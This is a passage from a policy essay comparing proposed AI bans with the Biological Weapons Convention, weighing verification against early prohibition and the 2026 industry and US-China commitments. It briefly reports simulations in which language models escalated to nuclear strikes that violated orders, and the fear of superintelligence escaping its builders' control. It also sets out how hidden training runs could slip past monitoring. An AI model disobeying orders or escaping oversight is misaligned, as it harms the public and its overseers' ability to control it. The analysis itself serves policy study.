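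The theory also leaves out politics. Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty caused by domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). The BWC shows that states can agree on a technology in the dead zone if they are willing to forgo verification. The theory explains why they would forgo it but doesn't predict whether they would comply.

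### Why inspection itself can threaten security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that arms control is rare because the inspections that reveal cheating can also show a rival where to attack. Without that danger, rivals should often be able to agree on limits, since arms races are expensive and a government can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival look around.

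Their model has one government that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving aside the lower value that governments put on the future, the first government will keep its promise if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the cheater would lose from the agreement, G is how much better having the weapon is for the cheater than being punished, and k is what the effort costs. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

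With invented values of 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k, a 10% chance of quick success requires a detection chance of at least 22%, and a 20% chance of success requires about 63%. But the inspected government will accept only limited openness. If it thinks inspections with more than a 50% chance of detection would expose its defenses, an agreement is possible when the chance of quick success is 10% but not when it is 20%.

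The model assumes that everyone learns immediately when a secret effort succeeds. That was not true of the Soviet biological arsenal, and it might not be true of an AI system that its owner uses privately. If success can stay hidden, detection has to be better than the formula implies.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the Gulf War. They argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even after he had suspended his weapons programs, because he feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow him. The office that had hidden the weapons also ran his personal security, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. This argument persuasively explains why Iraq acted as if it still had the programs. But Coe and Vaynman go too far when they say that there would have been no war in 2003 if inspections hadn't threatened Saddam's security, since some American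 officials wanted him gone whether or not he had disarmed.

Inspectors can sometimes check compliance without learning much else. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first wanted inspections anywhere at any time, but then realized they could not accept such inspections at home. They settled for less access and a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

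Nobody has an equivalent sensor for AI. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, whereas researchers can't yet look inside an AI system and agree on whether it will cause harm. Verification is probably hardest for a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. To confirm that a human makes the decision, an inspector would have to study a country's most secret software and procedures, and might learn how to disable them.

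### What outsiders could see of a forbidden AI project

The largest AI training runs are hard to hide because they need tens of thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and as much electricity as a town. A big data center is similar in this way to the battleships that the great powers limited in 1922 without any inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials at the time considered such ships "easy to count and difficult to hide." But a data center, unlike a battleship, has more than one use. It can run a bank's software one week and train a forbidden system the next, and satellites that can locate the building can't detect the change.

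Smaller projects are much harder to detect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An unmonitored cluster at that limit, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would need about five years to reach the cap. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. If they cut the requirement to a tenth, the same cluster could do the equivalent work in six months. The draft would therefore ban that research too, but a small team could develop new algorithms with little equipment.

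Export controls on drones show how a limit of this kind can lose coverage as technology changes. In 1987 a group of states agreed to restrict exports of drones above a certain range and payload, which were easy to recognize as military. Volpe reports that by 2012 the controls covered only 7% of drone systems, because most newer ones were smaller.

Internal use is also hard to detect, because a company can run a trained system for its own research on the same chips that serve its customers, without selling it or telling anyone. With autonomous weapons, the difficulty is that outsiders can see the drone but not how much its operator decides, and a software update could quickly turn a permitted weapon into a forbidden one. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

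### The proposals beside biological weapons

The table compares the proposed AI bans with biological weapons on six points that mattered in the BWC's history. The AI entries are judgments about bans that nobody has yet tested.

| | Biological weapons | AI control of nuclear launch | Certain autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit to a violator | Low for most states | Low, apart from surer retaliation after a surprise attack | High in battle, especially when jamming cuts the link to an operator | Potentially enormous, if the builder can control it |
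| Existing revulsion | Old and strong | Strong fear of accidental nuclear war | Some, though armies openly develop autonomy | Public worry, but no settled revulsion |
| Visibility | Low | Very low | High for the weapon, low for the degree of human control | High for the largest training runs, low for the rest |
| Who holds the technology | States held the weapons; firms and universities do most of the biology | Nuclear-armed states | States, arms makers and commercial drone firms | Mainly a few private firms |
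| Cost of restraint if others cheat | Limited for states with nuclear weapons or protection | Small | Serious in a long war | Possibly a decisive loss of power |
| Chances of exposure by insiders | Real but slow; the first major Soviet defector left after 14 years | Low, since few people have access | Moderate, since many soldiers and engineers know, and enemies capture wreckage | Good in a private firm, lower in a secret state project |

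Handing a nuclear launch to AI has a small benefit. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, although it reportedly left the final step to officers in a bunker. But current AI also gives governments reasons for caution. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now old, but a 2025 study of 12 newer ones found similar behavior, including nuclear strikes that violated orders. These simulations don't show what a military system would do, but the results could deter even generals who don't find AI repugnant.

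The benefit of superintelligence depends heavily on whether its builder could control it. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue in Paxton's collection that the most contagious engineered pathogens are useless as weapons because nobody could control their spread. If governments came to believe that superintelligence was useless to them for the same reason, they would have little reason to cheat, and a ban would be much more like the BWC. The leading AI companies are trying to build it, so they evidently expect to benefit.

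The involvement of private firms in AI could help or hurt a ban. A government that wants to comply can use ordinary law against a company, as Article IV of the BWC provides for, and employees can resign and talk to journalists far more easily than Soviet weapons scientists could. But Fujimoto and Benz warn that companies competing for the lead may give too little weight to national interests. A government may also decide that its own companies' success is a national interest, and protect them.

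### When building the system is the danger

A hidden biological arsenal does most of its harm if somebody uses it. The Soviet Union never used its arsenal in war, so the known deaths came from accidents such as the one at Sverdlovsk. The norm against use, the fear of retaliation and the weapons' limited military value could still protect people after the ban on possession failed.

Autonomous weapons are similar, since they kill nobody while they are in storage. A launch system is more dangerous to have because, once switched on, it might act on a false alarm. People calling for a ban on superintelligence mainly fear that it would escape its builders' control. That could happen during training, testing or internal use at a company, without anyone deciding to attack. Many researchers doubt that it would happen, but if the fear is justified, a rule against using superintelligence as a weapon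 would come too late to help.

Biological weapons and AI differ in degree. A laboratory working on a very contagious pathogen could also cause a disaster by accident, and a hostile government could deliberately use an advanced AI system that it fully controlled. But the biological record provides the strongest evidence for restraint in use, the kind of restraint that would protect people least from an AI system that is dangerous to build.

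Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states can't verify limits on a technology, they should try to regulate observable behavior instead. The United States has done this in space by promoting a norm against destructive anti-satellite tests, which leave debris that other countries can track. Vaynman and Volpe admit that this approach lets governments respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a drone strike that breaks the rules, because investigators can examine the wreckage and other states can impose penalties before the next one. Responding afterward would not help with a mistaken nuclear launch, and with superintelligence it would be possible only if someone were still able to respond.

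Delays in exposing violators are also more serious for superintelligence. The world could still respond when Yeltsin admitted the Soviet biological weapons program, but a government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage before it was exposed might not fear later penalties.

### Which proposals most resemble the BWC

The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch most resembles the BWC. Governments have little to gain by breaking it and lose little if a rival does, and outsiders can't check it. The same selection effect may also apply, since both governments may have meant to keep humans in control anyway. But the promise is only a statement by two leaders, without the BWC's legal force or its 189 parties.

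A ban on certain autonomous weapons would resemble the ban on chemical weapons more than the ban on biological weapons, because soldiers have a use for these weapons and others could see the results of their use. But chemical inspectors can test a sample for a banned substance, and no comparable test can show whether a human approved a strike. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no inspectors, so governments rely on their own intelligence to check compliance with its ban on blinding lasers. Any new protocol to the convention would probably work the same way.

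Of the proposed AI prohibitions, a ban on superintelligence least resembles the BWC. The largest superintelligence projects would be easier to detect than a biological weapons program, and company employees might expose others. But the firms and governments able to break the ban expect far more from AI than most states expected from biological weapons, and they would have more to fear from a rival who cheated. They are closer to the Soviet leadership, which wanted biological weapons badly enough to break the BWC, than to the many governments that never started a program.

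## Whether to adopt an AI prohibition that cannot be verified

Some campaigners want governments to prohibit the most dangerous uses of AI soon, while some researchers want a reliable way to check compliance first. Both cite the Biological Weapons Convention but rely on different parts of its history.

### What each side takes from the BWC

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a public statement that two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines," which are things AI systems must never do or be used for. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The organizers give examples, such as AI control of nuclear launches and systems that copy themselves without human permission, but leave the choice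 of red lines to governments.

To show that such an agreement is possible, the organizers write that rivals negotiated and ratified the BWC and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "at the height of the Cold War." Relations between the superpowers were thawing by 1972, but the organizers are mostly right that distrustful governments can agree on treaties. The BWC is much weaker evidence that a treaty will restrain them. The United States had already given up its biological weapons and the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its program, so neither gave up a weapon in exchange for the other's promise. Nixon privately called the BWC a "jackass treaty." The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent, because the superpowers shared the aim of keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, and inspectors check the members that have none.

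In their statement, the organizers demand "clear and verifiable" red lines, and they want an independent body to check them. They have also added the Chemical Weapons Convention to their list of precedents, pointing out that its inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. That treaty supports their proposal better than the BWC does.

Critics answer that the Soviet Union, one of the two main parties to the BWC, cheated on an enormous scale. That objection is only as strong as the Soviet Union is representative of the states that matter. This is doubtful for biological weapons, since most members never had a program, but more reasonable for AI, because only a few countries can build the most advanced systems and cheating by one of them could defeat the purpose of a ban.

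In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) draw the most explicit lesson for AI, which is that verification is essential. They compared the BWC with nuclear inspections, the American-Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the chemical weapons treaty, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls. They concluded that the Soviet program went undetected under the BWC because the treaty relied on states to report on themselves.

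The view that the BWC should have included verification depends on two historical claims. One is that inspections would have caught or deterred the Soviet Union, which is plausible for a program with dozens of sites. The other is that Moscow would have signed a treaty with inspections, which is probably false. James Leonard, the American negotiator, thought the alternative to an unverified treaty was no treaty. If he was right, anyone who considers verification essential has to accept that the world would have been no worse off without the BWC, which Wasil and colleagues do not argue.

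Their other cases also show that inspections achieve less than "essential" suggests. An Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, while Iran was already under nuclear inspection. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty banning them. But in Iran's case, inspectors turned an accusation from the government's enemies into a finding that others could act on. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its program in return for sanctions relief. When the United States left that deal in 2018, inspectors could still report that Iran was complying, though this did not save the agreement. The evidence that inspections help governments respond to violations is better than the evidence that they prevent them.

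### The case for a ban first

The first reason to adopt a ban before anyone can verify it is that governments can use it as grounds to pass laws at home. This matters more for AI than it did for biological weapons, because private companies do most AI development. Each country may be able to enforce the ban within its borders even if other countries can't verify it, since a prosecutor with a warrant can read a company's internal messages and question its engineers, while foreign inspectors probably won't be allowed to do either.

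A domestic law implementing the ban would work only if the government wanted to enforce it. BWC members were slow to pass such laws. The American administration "has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation" on AI, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A treaty might change that, but a government that opposes domestic rules is unlikely to ratify one.

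A ban also helps insiders by making it an offense to train a dangerous system. The law can protect an engineer who reports an employer for that offense, whereas without a ban the engineer may only be leaking a trade secret. In 2025, California adopted a law that shields some employees of large AI developers when they report catastrophic risks. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

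People who want verification first can reply that legal protection for whistleblowers is weakest in secret government projects, where it matters most, because a scientist there can't expect that government's courts to help. Vladimir Pasechnik could report on Soviet biological weapons only by defecting. Still, a few reports from inside private firms would be worth having, and getting them doesn't require another government's consent.

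Supporters of an early ban also worry that once armies depend on a weapon and companies profit from it, both will resist a ban. The talks on autonomous weapons support this argument. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), seven countries proposed opening negotiations on binding rules at the November conference in Geneva, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Activists also say that armed drones able to strike targets on their own are already in use. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who also chairs the BWC talks.

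The timetable for AI in general is slipping too. On 24 November 2026, about five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, the UN secretary-general asked for safeguards within another year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

The history of biological weapons fits the argument about timing reasonably well. The Soviet program had powerful defenders, while most other governments had no program to protect. But the leading AI companies are already trying to build superintelligence, so it may be too late to ban it before anyone has a stake in it.

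Finally, exposing a program has greater consequences under a ban, because other governments can object to it as a breach of law, as Britain and the United States did in Moscow in 1990. This helps governments that want to act but doesn't force any to do so, and the Soviet Union and South Africa faced very few consequences when their programs came to light.

### The case for verification first

A ban that nobody can check may give honest governments false assurance. They might spend less on intelligence and defenses and be less prepared if a rival cheats. American officials used a form of this argument in 2001 against the proposed BWC protocol. Wasil and colleagues quote Ambassador Donald Mahley, who said the protocol would let a violator "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities."

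Mahley was objecting to weak verification, which could mislead governments more than no verification, because a clean inspection report is reassuring and a treaty that openly lacks inspectors should not be. The BWC offers little evidence on whether governments were misled, since Western intelligence on the Soviet program was poor both before and after the treaty. The lack of monitoring does not seem to have made today's experts complacent. In NTI's essay collection, the editors complain that it has made the purpose of other countries' biological work very hard to know.

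One-sided restraint is a more serious problem. Suppose a country gains M if both it and its rival obey a ban, and loses L if it obeys while the rival cheats, in each case compared with having no ban. If q is the chance that the rival obeys, the country should prefer an unverified ban when:

q × M > (1 − q) × L, or q > L / (L + M)

With invented values of 10 for M and 2 for L, the country needs to believe there is only a 17% chance that its rival will obey. If L is 40, it needs to be 80% sure. The United States was close to the first case in 1972. It had already given up biological weapons and could retaliate with nuclear ones, so it could sign without trusting Moscow very much. A country could likewise promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches without trusting its rival very much.

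Whether to adopt an unverified ban on superintelligence depends on whether the builder could control the system. If so, a country that obeyed while its rival cheated would lose a great deal, possibly its independence. If nobody could control it, the rival's system would endanger everyone, including countries that had ignored the ban. The country that obeyed would lose little by doing so, because building a second uncontrolled system would not have protected it. People who agree on how likely a rival is to cheat can therefore still disagree about the ban, because they disagree about whether superintelligence could be controlled.

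The third argument for waiting is that a weak treaty may stay weak. Once governments have signed a treaty, they can claim to have dealt with the problem, and those that prefer not to be inspected can block improvements. The BWC is the best example. Its members are still deciding how to study verification, 25 years after talks on a protocol collapsed.

Weak agreements sometimes lead to stronger ones. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the Geneva Protocol had no inspections, but 68 years later governments signed a chemical weapons treaty with inspections. This example only weakly supports an early AI ban, because AI changes far more in a year than chemical weapons did in a decade.

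Insisting on verification first could also delay a ban by decades. If governments had required verification in the BWC, there would probably still be no ban, and a country could openly build a biological arsenal. AI may face the same delay because it falls in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, where inspections tend to reveal too much for governments to accept. People who want to wait need some reason to think verification will be possible before the systems they want to prohibit are built.

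### Prohibiting now and checking what can be seen

Governments choosing between a complete ban without checks and no ban at all can instead prohibit only the activities that are easier to detect. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes how American and Soviet negotiators faced this choice over nuclear tests in early 1963. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. They never settled the difference, so the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries had a much better chance of detecting from a distance.

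The 1963 treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries kept testing underground for decades. If an AI agreement covered only the most visible activity, developers could likewise move to smaller or more scattered projects.

Governments could prohibit an entire AI activity now, monitor the parts they can see, and agree in advance what would count as a breach and what the consequences would be. They would have to rely on national law and insiders for the rest. The Biological Weapons Convention has a prohibition but no monitoring or agreed consequences, so its members have to argue about the evidence and the penalty at the same time, usually when relations are already bad. An agreed list of penalties would give hesitant governments fewer excuses for inaction, though it would not force anyone to impose them.

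Daley describes a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computing on certain chips, and would forbid runs above that amount that nobody had declared or monitored. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large data centers to keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. Penalties for a breach would increase in stages, perhaps from closer inspection to loss of access to the other country's market.

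This is less than a ban on superintelligence, since both countries could keep developing AI as long as they declared what they were doing. Daley thinks the warning would still be useful because it reduces the chance of a dangerous surprise, but he stresses that it has to come early. If monitors discover a forbidden training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model, they will be too late to stop it. The BWC's members learned about the Soviet program after it had been running for most of two decades, and a similar delay would make this agreement useless.

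He also admits that the bargain works only if both countries want it. No verification system can make a country want restraint, and a country that expected a small lead to become a permanent advantage would have no reason to give its rival notice.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that better verification tools could make an agreement harder to reach, because software that is better at spotting violations is also better at spying.

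Even a narrow set of records can reveal a lot. A series of compliance reports from a data center might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these clues with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to work out when the next model is due. It could also store the data and analyze them years later with better software. So a government deciding what to hand over has to guess what its rival's future systems will be able to infer.

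If new software can extract more from a government's records, a cautious government will hand over less. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, so politicians in the other country demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China's records give the United States a 60% chance of detecting a violation, and Congress insists on at least 50%. New software then makes the same records more revealing about China's laboratories. China hands over less, which lowers the chance of detection to 40% even with the new software, and the agreement fails although the monitoring technology has improved.

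The figure that Congress insists on is a political judgment, a point Daley takes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Scientists can estimate how likely an instrument is to miss a violation, but they can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Neither three inspections nor seven came from a calculation. Both sides of the debate over a full test ban had technical arguments, but these did not settle how much certainty to require. Opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and they treated this real possibility as proof that no ban could be verified. Supporters replied that the trick would be difficult and that getting caught would have serious consequences.

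A limit on AI computing would produce the same kind of dispute. Governments would have to decide how large a hidden training run they must be able to detect, how quickly they must detect it, and how to count a run split among several sites. More efficient training could let a developer build a forbidden system while staying under the limit. Some objections to the limit would expose real flaws, but others would come from people who opposed any agreement and wanted a respectable reason to reject this one.

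Daley proposes ways to slow this cycle but does not claim they would stop it. He wants monitoring systems that confirm compliance, reveal as little else as possible, and let the inspected country see what the monitors collected and kept. He wants independent teams to test claims about how somebody could cheat, under rules agreed beforehand, so that opponents can't invent a new technical crisis whenever an agreement is close. He also wants scientists from rival countries to start testing methods together before their governments negotiate. AI would need a much faster process than nuclear testing did, where an international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later went into a comprehensive test ban treaty.

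Nobody has tried to monitor AI under a treaty, so Daley's cycle is a prediction based on nuclear history. He concedes that nobody knows whether such limited disclosure would work against a determined government. But the prediction is a problem for people who want to wait for verification, since the standard for verification may rise as fast as the technology improves. It should also worry people who want a ban first and expect to add checks later.

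The American proposal to use AI to verify the BWC faces the same difficulty. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could help members collect and compare information, but could not create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

### The unverified AI commitments of 2026

In 2026, AI companies and governments made or changed several commitments that outsiders could not fully check. None is a treaty, but they give some idea of how such promises fare under pressure.

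Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company that pauses alone may fall behind, which is the problem with one-sided restraint. But Anthropic changed its promise openly, so competitors and critics knew about the change, whereas the states that violated the BWC remained parties to it and hid their violations.

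Anthropic accepted some loss to keep a different limit. According to the organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the company's $200 million contract with the US Department of War restricted the use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in early 2026 it refused to drop those terms. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits. One possible reason for the difference is that a company's losses from refusing a contract term are limited, whereas a company that pauses could lose its place in the industry. The customer would also have known immediately if Anthropic had dropped the restrictions.

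On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page voluntary document. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous behavior, such as hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board would then review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no formal means of enforcement.

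The companies later agreed to some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they told officials on 3 December that they would form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then. This was faster than the BWC's parties, who took 11 years to agree on their first declarations, and it gives modest support to the idea of making a promise first and adding checks afterward. But deadlines are easy to set, and none of these had yet arrived.

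The companies will also hire their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. She has an interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI audits, but the question is fair, since an auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient.

Even a voluntary promise can have legal effects. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that publicly signed the accord and then ignored it might be charged with deception. Nobody has tested this, and it would depend on regulators wanting to bring the case.

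The pledges to embed outside evaluators in AI companies offer checks before there is a prohibition, which reverses the usual order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could learn things that no satellite can show, and a company has less to fear from experts it has invited than from a rival government's inspectors. However, the company can presumably withdraw the invitation, and without a shared rule it isn't clear what the evaluators should report as a breach. Amodei also called for coordination within the industry and between countries. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats such warnings from company leaders as a reason for urgent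 work on international law.

All of these company pledges are weaker evidence about treaties than they may seem. A company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, whereas a government usually needs its legislature's approval to join a treaty and has to give notice before leaving. Companies also face daily pressure from competitors and investors, so they may break their promises sooner. On the other hand, governments could turn a company's voluntary promise into law and punish anyone who broke it, while no authority could do the same to the United States and China.

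The talks between those two countries are therefore more relevant, although they have produced less so far. In September 2026 both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI." In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

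The incident channel slightly resembles the early warning Daley has in mind. But each country would decide what to report, as BWC members do on their confidence-building forms. A government is more likely to report an accident that threatens both countries than a project it wants to hide.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Bessent added that competition between the two countries would not affect it. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. This is some evidence for the Global Call's claim that rivals can cooperate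 on one danger while competing in other ways.

The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent's description leaves open which operations are "major" and what a human must do to be "involved." One government might count an officer who approves a computer's plan in a few seconds as involved, while the other might not. Agreeing on what those two words mean would not require inspections, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
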